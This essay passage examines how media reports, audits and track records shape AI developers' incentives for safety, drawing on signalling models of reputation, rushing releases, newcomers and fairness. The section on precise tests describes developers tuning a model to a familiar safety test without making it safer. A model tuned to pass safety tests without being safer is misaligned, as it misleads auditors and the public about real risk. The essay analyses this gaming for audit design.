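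Reputation can reward safety only if people find out which developers are safe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates developers who choose whether to make safe products and users who can pay for reliable media reports about them. If every user follows a source that is right with probability q, users adopt safe products with probability q and unsafe ones with probability 1 − q. Developers then profit from safety if it costs less than 2q − 1 times the value of being adopted. That limit is 80 percent of the value when the source is right 90 percent of the time, but only 20 percent when it is right 60 percent of the time. In the simulations, safe development collapsed when reports were too unreliable, or when either good reporting or safety cost too much.

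Publicity sometimes changes what AI companies do. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite a 2024 Vox investigation of contract clauses that barred departing OpenAI employees from disparaging the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the investigation. Journalists can read a contract, but they would find it much harder to discover that a company had cut short the safety work on a model.

### Spending a good name

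A developer can also use up its reputation deliberately. In the example with unclear results, trust is worth $38 million per model, the difference between the two developers' average earnings. Suppose a developer could gain $100 million by rushing one release but would permanently lose this trust. If each future release matters to the developer 90 percent as much as the one before it, the lost trust is worth $342 million, more than the gain from rushing. If each matters only half as much as the one before it, the lost trust is worth $38 million and rushing pays. A 50 percent chance that nobody ever finds out would halve the expected loss in both cases.

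A race between developers makes the future worth less to each of them, because a company that falls behind may have no later releases to protect. It can also increase the immediate prize if the first company to release a much better model wins customers that its rivals can't win back. If the prize were $500 million, even the more patient developer would rush.

A record of careful conduct on ordinary releases is weak evidence about a release with far more at stake. The developer may have been careful because it had little to gain from cutting corners. An auditor can allow for this by assuming more variation between releases when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

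### When a more precise test backfires

More precise audits usually strengthen the incentive to make models safe, but not when developers can improve their results without improving their models. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, analyse applicants who can put effort into looking better on a test. The effort doesn't make them better, but it is easier for good applicants than for bad ones. The evaluator sees the effort with some random error and approves anyone whose result is high enough. A developer would be in this position if it tuned a model to a familiar safety test without making it safer in use.

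At first, extra precision helps the evaluator because fewer applicants pass or fail by luck. But it also makes the effort less risky, so more unqualified applicants decide it is worthwhile. Once the test is very precise, luck hardly affects the results, and further precision mainly attracts more unqualified applicants.

In Si and Zhou's numerical example, applicants' quality is spread evenly from 5 to 15, and the evaluator benefits only from approving those above 11. Their formula implies that as the random error disappears, everyone above about 7.8 makes the effort and gets approval. About 45 percent of the approvals then go to unqualified applicants.

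This result depends on the decision being yes-or-no. In a variant where applicants gain gradually from a better reputation, Si and Zhou find that more precision always makes the results more informative. The problem also disappears if the evaluator commits in advance to a high standard, although this means rejecting more good applicants. Without that commitment, the evaluator is tempted to lower the standard to let in good applicants, and unqualified applicants anticipate this. An AI auditor could protect itself by publishing a demanding standard and refusing to relax it after seeing the results.

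AI audits are probably much too noisy for excessive precision to be a problem yet. Si and Zhou also find that if the evaluator is optimistic enough about applicants from the start, no applicant makes any effort and the evaluator approves everyone, however precise the test is. This result is more relevant to trusted developers.

### Newcomers

An auditor who distrusts newcomers in general will ask for stronger evidence from a careful newcomer than from an established developer. With the 15 percent prior probability of an unsafe model from the earlier release example, a newcomer needs a result at least 3.5 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. A developer with a 2 percent prior could release its model without any favourable evidence.

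Precise audits help newcomers most because the auditor knows least about them. In the scoring example, switching to the more precise audit reduces the variance of the auditor's final estimate from 70 to 28 for a newcomer, but only from 40 to 22 for a developer with four past models.

A newcomer may also never get the chance to build a record. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which an employer repeatedly chooses between two workers, one of whom looks very slightly better at first. In a job like scientific research, where news is mostly good, the employer tries the favourite, soon grows less confident if no breakthrough comes, and then gives the other worker an equal chance. In a job like flying a plane, where news is mostly bad, each uneventful day makes the favourite look safer, so the other worker gets a chance only if the favourite fails.

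Evidence about a developer's safety comes mostly from incidents, so a good reputation usually takes years without one to build. If a government or a large customer always picks the developer with the slightly better reputation, that developer will build up such a record while its rival has none. Some tests can give a newcomer strong evidence in its favour sooner, for example if its safeguards survive an attack that defeated most of its competitors'.

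*Safety vs. Performance* (2024) argues that a new company can enter the market with less stringent safety because an incumbent has more to lose from a safety scandal. If the public watches small newcomers less closely, auditors have a reason to be stricter with them. Some initial distrust of newcomers is also necessary, because a company with a bad record could otherwise escape that record by releasing its next model through a new subsidiary.

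### Is it fair to judge a model by its maker?

Critics of using track records can object that an auditor should judge each model on its own evidence. Otherwise, a developer suffers for past conduct it can't change, even if it has reformed or the people who made its worst decisions have left.

The usual reply is that a company's conduct, unlike a person's race, is a choice. A developer that hid an incident could have disclosed it, and if auditors ignored the concealment, the developer would have less reason to disclose the next one. The stakes also differ from those in hiring. A developer has no right to expose the public to a dangerous model, so it is reasonable to make the developer bear some of the burden of the auditor's uncertainty.

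This argument supports using a developer's own record but gives little support for using its country's. A company can't control what others in its country do, so an auditor who marks it down for their conduct is acting much like Phelps's employer. The auditor can often use more specific evidence than the country's record. For example, if local law doesn't require companies to report incidents, the auditor can ask whether this company reports them anyway.

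Accuracy isn't a complete defence either. The auditor in the example with unclear results was right that the distrusted developer often skipped safety work, but the auditor's strictness had helped cause this. Onuchic also disputes the idea that discrimination based on correct inference is unfortunate but efficient, partly because evaluators often choose how they learn about people. An auditor who could run a better test has a weaker excuse for relying on a group average.

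The argument from choice fails completely for newcomers, who have done nothing an auditor could hold against them. An auditor can still fairly ask them for more evidence, as long as the audit is precise enough to produce that evidence when the model is safe.
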